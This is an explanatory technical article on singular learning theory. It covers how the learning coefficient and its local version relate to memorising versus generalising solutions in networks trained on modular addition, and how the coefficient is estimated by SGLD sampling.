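# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks as measured by the learning coefficient of singular learning theory

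## What are memorising and generalising solutions, and what is the learning coefficient?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks usually have more parameters than the examples can determine, so many different settings fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Some of these settings amount to a record of the examples, while others carry out a rule that also gives the right answer on examples not used in training. The learning coefficient, a number defined in 2001 by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, may help to tell them apart. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Watanabe built. Roughly, it measures how much room the parameters have to change before the fit gets noticeably worse.

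A loss measures how badly a network does on an example. The empirical loss, or training loss, is the average loss over the training examples. The population loss is the expected loss over the distribution that the examples come from. In most applications, practitioners can't compute the population loss, so they estimate it with the test loss, which is the average loss on examples held back from training.

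### Two ways to fit a table of sums

The standard test case is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 97$, the sum of 60 and 50 is 13. There are only $97^2 = 9{,}409$ pairs, so the whole task fits in one table, and the population loss is the average loss over that table.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, follow the usual setup of drawing training pairs at random from the table. They give each number to the network as a separate symbol, a vector with a single 1 in it, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare the task to a Sudoku, since the network sees part of the table and has to fill in the blanks.

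Suppose the training set holds half the table, 4,704 sums. A network can fit it by storing the 4,704 answers. If it does only this, it gets every training sum right, but on the rest it does no better than guessing, which is right one time in 97. A memorising solution is a set of parameters like this, which fits the training examples one by one and does poorly on new examples from the same source.

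A generalising solution fits the training examples by a rule that also holds on new examples from the same source. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) trained on modular addition, and found such a rule. The networks represent each number as an angle and add numbers by adding their angles, as rotations about a circle.

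Both definitions concern only inputs from the same source as the training data. A network can generalise across the whole table and still fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source.

A large enough network always has memorising solutions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites a result that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, including random labels. Generalising solutions are harder to find, even when a rule exists. Power and colleagues trained a network on the table for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, and it never generalised within their training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

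A network sometimes reaches a memorising solution first and a generalising one later. When Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97, training accuracy came close to perfect in under a thousand steps, while accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. They named this grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. Nanda and colleagues found that the switch is less sudden inside the network than the accuracy suggests. The rotation mechanism grows gradually and the memorising components disappear only afterwards, so the network contains some of each for a long period of training.

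Research on language models uses "memorisation" differently, to mean the verbatim recall of text. Put loosely, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a training passage as memorised when the model gives it an unusually high probability. The paper requires a comparison with similar text from outside the training set, because a good model can often guess text it has not seen. The open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token snippets of unseen Wikipedia text about 24% as often as snippets it had trained on. Memorisation in this sense is defined for each passage separately, and a model that can recite a whole book may also predict new text very well. A memorising solution, by contrast, is a setting of all the parameters that by definition does badly on new examples.

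### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinkage

Take a loss $L(w)$ with a minimum at $w^*$, and pick a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Collect all the parameter settings near $w^*$ whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$, and call the volume of that region $V(\varepsilon)$. As the tolerance shrinks, the region shrinks too, and the learning coefficient records how fast. For the losses that the theory covers (they have to be analytic, roughly meaning that a power series describes them near each point), Watanabe showed that for small $\varepsilon$

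$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which is always a rational number. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number of at least 1, and $c$ is a constant. A small $\lambda$ means the region shrinks slowly, so near-optimal parameters are plentiful.

The simplest example is the one-parameter loss $w^2$. The loss stays within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $w^4$ the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Both losses have a single minimum at zero, but $w^4$ is much flatter near it.

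With two parameters, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ is below $\varepsilon$ on a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and does not depend on $w_2$, the region is a strip running the length of the parameter space, and $\lambda$ is only 1/2.

The product $w_1^2 w_2^2$ is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minima form a cross made of the two axes. On the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the near-optimal region has area $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$. The exponent is still 1/2, but the area also has a logarithmic factor, so $m = 2$. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each region shrinks when the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

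| Loss | Volume within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 10 |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 1 | 10 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/\varepsilon))$ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.9 |

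For a loss $w_1^{2k_1} w_2^{2k_2}$, the learning coefficient is the smaller of $1/(2k_1)$ and $1/(2k_2)$, and the multiplicity is the number of factors that tie for smallest. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, guarantees that some change of variables puts any analytic loss into this product form near its minima. If the change of variables scales volume in proportion to $u_j^{h_j}$ in the new variable $u_j$, then $(h_j + 1)/(2k_j)$ replaces $1/(2k_j)$.

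We can check this on the bowl by substituting $w_1 = u$ and $w_2 = uv$. The loss becomes $u^2(1 + v^2)$ and areas pick up a factor $|u|$, so $k = 1$, $h = 1$ and $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$, as before. People do this calculation by hand for small models, but it is infeasible for most real networks, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ can also be interpreted in terms of information. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, count the bits needed to single out the near-optimal region within a larger ball of parameters. When the excess loss allowed in that region is already small, halving it multiplies the region's volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$, so singling out the region takes about $\lambda$ more bits. Each halving takes half a bit for the one-parameter bowl and a quarter of a bit for the flat-floored $w^4$.

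### Why neural networks fall below half the parameter count

Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models. In a regular model, different parameter settings give different predictions, and any small change to the parameters changes the predictions to first order (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). The population loss then rises quadratically in all $d$ directions around the best setting, and $\lambda = d/2$. Apart from the factor of a half, this is the traditional measure of complexity, the number of parameters. It is the same for every solution of a regular model, so it cannot distinguish a memorising solution from a generalising one.

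A singular model breaks these conditions, typically because many parameter settings give the same function. Neural networks are singular. For example, a common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If we double the weights coming into such a neuron and halve the weights going out, the network still computes the same function. The loss is flat in that direction, and flat directions make $\lambda$ less than $d/2$.

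In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet points out that the rescaling trick is not very interesting by itself, since it works more or less everywhere. He says the important point is that different solutions have different amounts of freedom. He illustrates the difference with a simplified example of a loss in ten variables. Around one minimum, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, and the coefficient is 10/2. Around another, it looks like a sum of eight squares, with two variables left free, and the coefficient is 8/2.

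In a real network, this second kind of freedom can come from parts that the solution does not use. Levine's example is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

Cullen and colleagues call $2\lambda$ the local effective dimension. This is a helpful way to think of it, but $2\lambda$ is not a literal count of directions. For example, the loss $w^4$ has one parameter and no flat direction, yet its effective dimension is one half.

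### The local version

Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole model, with the volume taken over the entire parameter space. Training ends at one setting of the parameters, so comparing memorising and generalising solutions requires a coefficient for each. Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the same exponent with the volume taken only over a small ball around the solution $w^*$.

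The local learning coefficient (LLC) can differ between points that fit equally well, because it depends on the shape of the loss around each point. For example, the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero everywhere on both axes. Away from the origin, the loss behaves like $w_2^4$ near a point on the axis $w_2 = 0$, so the LLC there is 1/4. Near a point on the other axis, it behaves like $w_1^2$, so the LLC is 1/2.

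Lau and colleagues define the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss. A network that has memorised half the addition table has a high loss on the other half, so it may not be at a minimum of the population loss. Cullen and colleagues instead use the loss on the fixed training set, which is near zero for both memorising and generalising solutions. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of solution, but the same network may have different coefficients under the two losses.

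### Changing coordinates

The idea that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones is older than the LLC. People usually measure sharpness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but the Hessian depends on the choice of parameters. For example, suppose the loss is $w^2$, as before, and we measure $w$ in units ten times as large, so that $w = 10u$. The loss becomes $100u^2$ and its second derivative rises from 2 to 200, though the model has not changed.

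In ReLU networks, the rescaling trick has the same effect without a change of units. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian in a network with one hidden layer, there are other minima that compute the same function and have arbitrarily large Hessians. They also showed that the raw volume of the low-loss region is no better as a measure, because by one standard definition it is infinite around every such minimum. They argued that flatness by these definitions can't explain why some minima generalise better, though they did not deny that the flatter minima found in practice tend to do so.

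The LLC does not have this problem. In the example with $w = 10u$, the length of the near-optimal interval shrinks from $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ to $0.2\,\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which changes the constant $c$ but leaves the exponent, which is the LLC, at $1/2$.

Lau and colleagues prove the general statement along the same lines. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies volumes near $w^*$ by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This factor can change $c$, but it can't change $\lambda$ or $m$ in the limit of small $\varepsilon$. The ReLU rescaling is a change of this kind, so Dinh's twins have the same LLC.

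The exponent is only guaranteed to stay the same if the change of coordinates has a smooth inverse. The inverse of $w = u^3$ is not smooth at zero, and this change turns the loss $w^2$ into $u^6$, so the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/6 when lengths are measured in $u$. Even with a smooth inverse, only the limiting behaviour as the tolerance goes to zero is protected, and the volume at any fixed tolerance changes with the coordinates.

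Although the LLC is invariant, it doesn't measure how simple a function is in itself. Lau and colleagues show this with a small model. It has one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 and computes $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a very simple function, such as one that returns its input, and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the data come from $f_1$, the best setting is $w = 1$, the excess loss grows like $(1-w)^2$, and the coefficient is 1/2. If they come from the lookup table, the best setting is $w = 0$, the excess loss grows like $w^{16}$, and the coefficient is 1/16.

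So in this model the lookup table has the lower coefficient. Lau and colleagues admit that the example feels contrived, since the parameters of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. Still, the definition doesn't require a memorising solution to have the higher coefficient. Showing that it does would take a separate argument about how much storing examples adds to a network's complexity.

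## Why would a memorising solution have a higher learning coefficient?

In Bayesian learning, if two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the lower learning coefficient is more probable, at least with enough data. Watanabe proved this under fairly broad conditions. His proof doesn't show that memorising solutions have higher coefficients, and in some models they don't, as the random lookup table example showed. The argument that they do in neural networks relies mostly on counting how many parameters a network must keep fixed to store its examples.

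### How the coefficient enters the posterior

Bayesian learning gives every setting $w$ of the parameters a weight. The weights before training are the prior. Training multiplies each weight by the probability that the network with parameters $w$ gives to the $n$ training answers, and rescaling the results gives the posterior. If the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, the multiplying factor is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the empirical loss. The unit of loss is then the nat, about 1.44 bits.

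A basin is a region around a solution in which the loss stays low. Its free energy is minus the logarithm of its total weight before rescaling,

$$F_n = -\log \int_{\text{basin}} e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior. The basin with the lower free energy has the larger share of the posterior.

We can estimate the integral from the volume law. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ has almost no weight, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which shrinks like $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives

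$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

For the one-parameter bowl $w^2$, the integral of $e^{-nw^2}$ is $\sqrt{\pi/n}$. Its negative logarithm is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ plus a constant, which agrees with $\lambda = 1/2$.

The full formula, which Lau and colleagues adapt from Watanabe, also has a term $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. They assume that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the population loss, and that no equally good setting nearby has a lower coefficient, since such a setting would dominate the integral. They also assume a limit on how noisy the comparison between $w^*$ and other settings can be. This last condition holds whenever some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly, but they say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

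In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) subtract one basin's free energy from another's to get the logarithm of the posterior odds between them. If two solutions have equal training loss, their free energies differ only through their learning coefficients. Suppose a memorising solution has $\lambda = 100$, a generalising one has $\lambda = 20$, and there are 1,000 training examples. The free energies then differ by $80 \log 1{,}000 \approx 553$ nats, so the odds in favour of the generalising solution are $10^{240}$ to one. These odds apply to Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet note that gradient descent is only hypothesised to follow them.

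The bounded remainder can still be large. Suppose the loss in the basin with $\lambda = 100$ is quadratic in 200 directions, and we reduce its curvature tenfold in each. The basin's free energy falls by $100 \log 10 \approx 230$ nats, though its coefficient has not changed. At $n = 1{,}000$, this is enough to outweigh a gap of 10 in the coefficient, but not a gap of 80.

When the training losses differ, which solution the posterior favours depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the memorising solution and a coefficient 10 lower. The higher loss raises its free energy by $0.01n$ nats, and the lower coefficient reduces it by $10 \log n$ nats.

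| Examples ($n$) | Cost of the extra loss | Saving from the lower coefficient | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | simple |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 | neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | complex |

The preference switches near $n = 9{,}100$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off in which a complex solution starts with a large penalty but makes up for it through a lower loss on every example. In the addition task, both kinds of solution fit the training half almost perfectly, so the first term hardly differs and the learning coefficient determines which solution is preferred.

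### Counting what has to stay in place

The free-energy formula does not determine whether memorising or general solutions have the lower coefficient. The usual intuition, which Urdshals and colleagues give in their introduction, is that a network that memorises uses a relatively large fraction of its weights, while one that finds a general solution uses few.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ can be calculated exactly for an idealised lookup table with one parameter for each of $N$ training examples. If the loss is the average squared error, each parameter has to stay near its own target, so the loss is proportional to a sum of $N$ squares and $\lambda = N/2$. For the 4,704 sums in half the addition table, $\lambda$ is 2,352, and it doubles if the training set doubles. If a rule instead has $k$ adjustable parameters, and the loss rises quadratically when any of them changes, its learning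 coefficient is $k/2$ however many training examples there are.

By the same count, the lookup table has the lower coefficient when $N$ is less than $k$. So we should expect memorising solutions to have a higher coefficient only when the training set is large enough.

A real network does not have a separate parameter for each example, but the coefficient is still $N/2$ at any exact fit where the $N$ training outputs can change independently. This means that for each example, some small change to the parameters alters the output on that example and, to first order, on no other. We can then use the $N$ outputs as coordinates, and the loss is again a sum of $N$ squares. A generalising solution can therefore have a coefficient below $N/2$ only if some outputs cannot change independently of the others. This is plausible for a network that has learned a rule, because changing one of the angles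 in the rotation mechanism affects every sum that uses it. But it doesn't follow merely from the network getting new examples right.

In a model that is linear in its parameters, every exact fit to the training set has the same learning coefficient, whether it generalises or not. Cullen and colleagues prove that the coefficient in such a model is $\lambda = r/2$, where $r$ is the number of independent combinations of parameters that affect the outputs. With squared error on a fixed training set, $r$ depends on the inputs and the architecture but not on the solution. Any difference in the coefficient between memorising and generalising solutions therefore has to come from the network being non-linear.

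The count also assumes that a rule leaves the rest of the network free, which is only partly true. An unused neuron's incoming weights are free, but its outgoing weights usually have to stay near zero so that it doesn't disturb the output. So in a wide network, neurons that the rule does not need can still raise the learning coefficient.

Cullen and colleagues derive learning coefficients for memorising and generalising solutions in a small network whose $K$ hidden neurons square their inputs, trained on addition modulo $p$. The coefficient is at most $pK/2$ for a memorising solution and $K(3p-1)/2$, almost three times that bound, for a typical generalising solution that uses all $K$ neurons. A generalising solution's coefficient falls below $pK/2$ only if it uses fewer than about a third of the neurons. The two formulas are not quite comparable, because the memorising one treats the hidden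 layer as frozen and so omits its weights' contribution. The formulas don't establish that memorising solutions have a higher coefficient, but the values that Cullen and colleagues estimated during training do fall as networks start to generalise.

Levine lists a closely related question as an open problem for the same type of network, fitted exactly to the whole addition table. The question is whether, in a region around a solution that uses the rotation mechanism, all the exact fits with the lowest coefficient also use that mechanism, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. This is open even in the first nontrivial case, which has $p = 5$ and nine hidden neurons.

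### The coefficient as a message length

Complexity can also be measured by message length. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest encoding of the data, counting the description of the model itself. The classical results assume regular models, but Urdshals and colleagues extend the principle to singular ones.

They imagine a sender who has to transmit $n$ observations to a receiver. Both know the network's architecture but only the sender knows the data. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a probability distribution that the network can represent, and then sends the data with short codewords for the observations that this distribution makes likely. The redundancy is the extra length compared with a code built from the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose redundancy is

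$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

plus a bounded remainder. Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient of the true distribution for that architecture.

The proof lays a grid over the distributions so that every distribution is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of some grid point, measured in extra nats per observation from using the grid point instead. Each grid point gets a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of its share of the parameter volume, so grid points with more volume get shorter codewords. A coarser grid adds more nats per observation, while a finer grid requires longer codewords. The best tolerance is of order $1/n$, because $n$ observations can't locate the true distribution more precisely than that. The first part of the message is then about $-\log V(1/n)$ nats long, which is $\lambda \log n$ to leading order.

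At $n = 1{,}000$, a learning coefficient of 20 adds about 138 nats (199 bits) to the description length, and a coefficient of 100 adds about 691 nats (997 bits). In a regular model, each parameter adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ nats, the amount needed to specify it to a precision of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem requires that the network can represent the true distribution and that the observations are independent draws from it. It also requires a finite set of possible observations, each with a probability above some fixed positive level under every setting of the network's parameters. Urdshals and colleagues regard the assumption of a finite set as a convenience. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, though they think it reasonable to treat separate chunks of training text as independent.

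The theorem is limited as an account of memorisation, mainly because its learning coefficient is that of the true distribution. It compares data from a simple source with data from a complicated one, rather than two ways of fitting the same data, one of which is wrong about the source. When Urdshals and colleagues discuss competing solutions, they use $nL + \lambda\log n$ as the message length, where $L$ is the population loss at each minimum.

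If we replace the 4,704 answers in half the addition table with random ones, a basin that memorises them has a free energy of at least 21,500 nats on average, whatever the architecture. This is because no code can transmit 4,704 random choices among 97 options in fewer than $4{,}704 \log 97 \approx 21{,}500$ nats on average. The free energy of the whole parameter space is the length of such a code, and the free energy of a single basin can't be lower than that of the whole space.

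But this limits the free energy, not the coefficient. The function $\sin(wx)$ has one parameter, and a suitable value of $w$ matches any pattern of plus and minus signs on as many suitably spaced points as we like. Its coefficient can't exceed 1/2 however many signs it stores. Storing many signs instead makes the basin extremely narrow, which affects the constant $c$ in the volume law. The counting argument therefore also assumes that a network stores examples by using many parameters, rather than by setting a few very precisely.

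Urdshals and colleagues use the link with coding to predict that a solution with a smaller surrounding region of near-optimal parameters should tolerate less rounding. They estimate that keeping the extra loss below $\varepsilon$ takes about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits for each of the $d$ parameters, so the bits needed rise in proportion to the learning coefficient $\lambda$. They present this as a less formal argument than the theorem. It compares the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the near-optimal region, but a cell of the right volume may still extend outside a long, thin region.

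### Why the formula for test error does not apply

Watanabe's theory also has a result about prediction, and it seems to connect a high coefficient directly to poor performance on new examples. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Its generalisation error $G_n$ is the amount by which its expected loss on a fresh example exceeds the floor, which is the loss of the true distribution itself. As Levine states the result,

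$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where the last term becomes negligible compared with $1/n$. With 1,000 examples, a coefficient of 20 gives an expected error of 0.02 nats, and a coefficient of 100 gives 0.1.

The free energy of the whole parameter space is the total loss from predicting the examples one at a time, each from the ones before it. The loss on the next example after $n$ examples is the increase in free energy from $n$ to $n+1$. Apart from the lowest loss the model can achieve, that increase is $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$, or about $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

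The result holds when the network can represent the true distribution, predictions are averaged over the whole posterior, and the new example comes from the same distribution as the training data. The coefficient describes the parameters that minimise the population loss.

A memorising solution does not meet that last condition. Suppose a network has stored half the addition table and gives all 97 answers equal probability for every other sum. Its loss is $\log 97 \approx 4.57$ nats on the unseen half, and about 2.3 nats averaged over the whole table. If its coefficient were 100, the formula would give $100/4{,}704 \approx 0.02$ nats. Even the lookup table's coefficient of 2,352 would give only 0.5 nats.

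The formula fails here because the network minimises the empirical loss rather than the population loss. Watanabe's result applies as the number of fresh samples, $n$, grows. The memorising network would make errors on each new batch of sums, so its total loss would grow in proportion to $n$ and its posterior probability would shrink towards zero. The remaining error, $\lambda/n$, is that of a posterior concentrated around parameters that give correct answers for the whole table.

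The local free-energy formula also assumes a minimum of the population loss. In practice, Lau and colleagues substitute the minimum that training finds on the empirical loss. They acknowledge that this loses something, because it uses the same data twice. They saw no ill effect in networks without non-linear activations, where the true coefficient is known. But that test does not cover a network that has memorised, because its empirical and population losses are far apart.

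### Treating the training set as the whole world

Cullen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the loss on the fixed training set, but this also changes the population. Their theorem on memorising solutions treats the data as uniform draws from a finite dataset. If that dataset is the training set, the empirical loss is the population loss, and the free-energy formula can be used to rank the two kinds of solution. Cullen and colleagues leave it to experiment to determine when training moves from one to the other.

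This changes the meaning of $n$, which now counts draws from the fixed set and can grow without limit as examples repeat. After $n$ draws, each entry in a lookup table of $N$ examples has come up about $n/N$ times, and specifying its parameter takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(n/N)$ nats plus a constant. In an actual training set each example appears once, so $n = N$, the logarithm is zero, and only the constants remain. So $\lambda\log n$ is a poor estimate of the information needed to memorise such a set, even though it gives the right ranking when $n$ is very large.

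More seriously, the learning coefficient loses its connection with test error if the training set is the whole population. A fresh example is then another draw from the training set, and a memorising network predicts it perfectly. Cullen and colleagues cite the $\lambda/n$ result as a link between low coefficients and good generalisation, but in their setting the result only concerns sums that the network has already seen.

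This version of the theory does not use the held-out half of the addition table. If we changed every answer in that half, the learning coefficients of all the solutions on the training half would stay the same, but different solutions would generalise.

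## How is the coefficient estimated in a trained network?

Since nobody can calculate the exact local learning coefficient (LLC) for most networks, Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They perturb the trained parameters at random, favouring settings with a low loss, and record how far the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a low coefficient.

### From average loss to a coefficient

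Suppose we sample parameters near a solution $w^*$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$. The number $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. By the volume law (ignoring its logarithmic factor), the volume of settings whose excess loss is close to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. If we weight these settings by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, their average excess loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ therefore recovers the coefficient, which gives the estimator

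$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

For the one-parameter bowl $w^2$, the samples follow a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. This variance is also the average loss, and multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of 1/2, which is the true coefficient.

The usual setting is $\beta = 1/\log n$. Watanabe proved in 2013 that the estimate is then correct on average as $n$ grows, provided that the samples come from this distribution and stay in a region where no weights have lower loss than $w^*$. For the 4,704 sums in half the addition table, $n\beta$ is about 556. A coefficient of 100 then corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.18 nats, which is large for a network whose training loss is almost zero. So the estimated LLC describes the basin up to roughly that height, rather than only the very bottom as the exact LLC does.

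### The sampling procedure

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big) + \text{noise},$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss on a small random batch of training examples, $\eta$ is the step size, and the noise has variance $\eta$ in each direction. The first term pushes the parameters towards lower loss. The second pulls them back to the trained solution with strength $\gamma$, and the noise keeps them from settling. The whole procedure has four stages:

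1. Start at the trained parameters $w^*$.
2. Take hundreds or thousands of SGLD steps, recording the batch loss at each one.
3. Discard the early steps, known as the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing.
4. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training, because computing the gradient already yields the batch loss.

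The pull toward the trained parameters replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC. Without the pull, the chain of samples could drift into a different basin. The replacement is inexact because the pull makes distant parameters unlikely but doesn't exclude them, whereas Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region.

### Choosing the settings

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, or the chain diverges and gives no estimate.

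The bowl $w^2$ illustrates the second problem. With no pull, the chain's long-run estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}/(1 - n\beta\eta/2)$, while the correct value is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. At $n\beta = 556$, a step size of 0.00036 gives 0.56 and a step size of 0.0018 gives 1. At about 0.0036 or above, the chain diverges. A steeper bowl requires a smaller step, so the steepest direction in a network limits the step size, and the chain then needs many steps to spread out along the shallow directions. For linear networks of increasing size, Lau and colleagues cut the step size from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and lengthened the chains from 10,000 steps to 50,000.

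They recommend a diagnostic from an older sampling method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which rejects some steps to correct for numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still calculate how often MALA would have accepted them, and they aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. Their guide says to increase the step size when acceptance is below this range, which appears to be a mistake, because larger steps cause more numerical error and so lower acceptance.

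The chain length is chosen by plotting the loss against the number of steps and running the chain until the loss is flat. If the loss is still drifting upward, even slowly, the coefficient can be seriously underestimated. In experiments on linear networks, the first 90% of every chain was discarded.

Estimates are sometimes negative, although the exact LLC never is. This happens when the chain reaches parameters with a lower loss than $w^*$. If the trained network has a loss of 0.02 and the samples average 0.01, then at $n\beta = 556$ the estimate is −5.6. A shorter chain or a smaller step makes this less likely, but the chain may then explore too little of the basin.

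A stronger pull also helps, but it distorts the estimate. For the loss $cw^2$, whose LLC is 1/2 for any positive $c$, perfect sampling gives $n\beta c/(2n\beta c + \gamma)$, which is close to 1/2 only if $n\beta c$ is much larger than $\gamma$. Otherwise the pull confines the samples more than the loss does, and a shallow direction is hard to distinguish from a flat one.

| $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Estimate for $w^2$ | Estimate for $0.001w^2$ |
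|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 556 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 72,382 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row has the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for language models. The last row corresponds to a million examples with $\beta = 1/\log n$, which Lau and colleagues used for their larger linear networks. They advise keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains, although they set it to 100 in some of their experiments.

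### Checks against known answers

Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficient for a few kinds of model. The most useful for testing are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no non-linear step in between. Such a network is always equivalent to a single matrix, but the minima of its loss have a complicated shape. The smallest example has two layers of one neuron each and a correct output of zero, which gives the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$. Miki Aoyagi published a general formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

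Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared SGLD estimates with this formula on randomly generated networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues report the same kind of test at six sizes, with 54 to 100 networks per size. The estimates lie close to the theoretical values across the whole range, though a few chains diverged and gave no estimate. The comparison is slightly inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the estimates are for one randomly chosen solution. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but were not certain.

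Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, developed this test into a benchmark. They generated solutions with different known LLCs within the same linear network, so a sampler's estimates have to distinguish between solutions as well as between networks. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each parameter's step size to the size of its recent gradients, was the most accurate of the five samplers they compared.

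They also explain why no existing theorem guarantees these results. Proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the minimum. In a linear network with $N$ layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the assumption fails with two or more layers. On the loss $w^4$, for instance, a chain that lands far enough from zero takes such a large step back that it ends up further away on the other side. Chains that stay near a minimum still recover the known coefficients, but why they do is an open theoretical problem, according to Hitchcock and Hoogland.

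Only weaker checks are available for non-linear networks. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, using 100 to 100,000 examples. The two methods agreed almost exactly, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. This supports using small batches, but both methods could share an error that the comparison would not reveal, since nobody knows the network's exact LLC.

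Lau and colleagues also tested whether the estimate, like the exact LLC, stays the same when they rescale the layers of a ReLU network. It stayed constant over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but only with step sizes they set by hand to match the rescaling. Ordinary SGLD would have needed an impractically small step. The term that pulls the sampler toward the trained weights is not invariant to rescaling either, because it depends on distance in the original coordinates.

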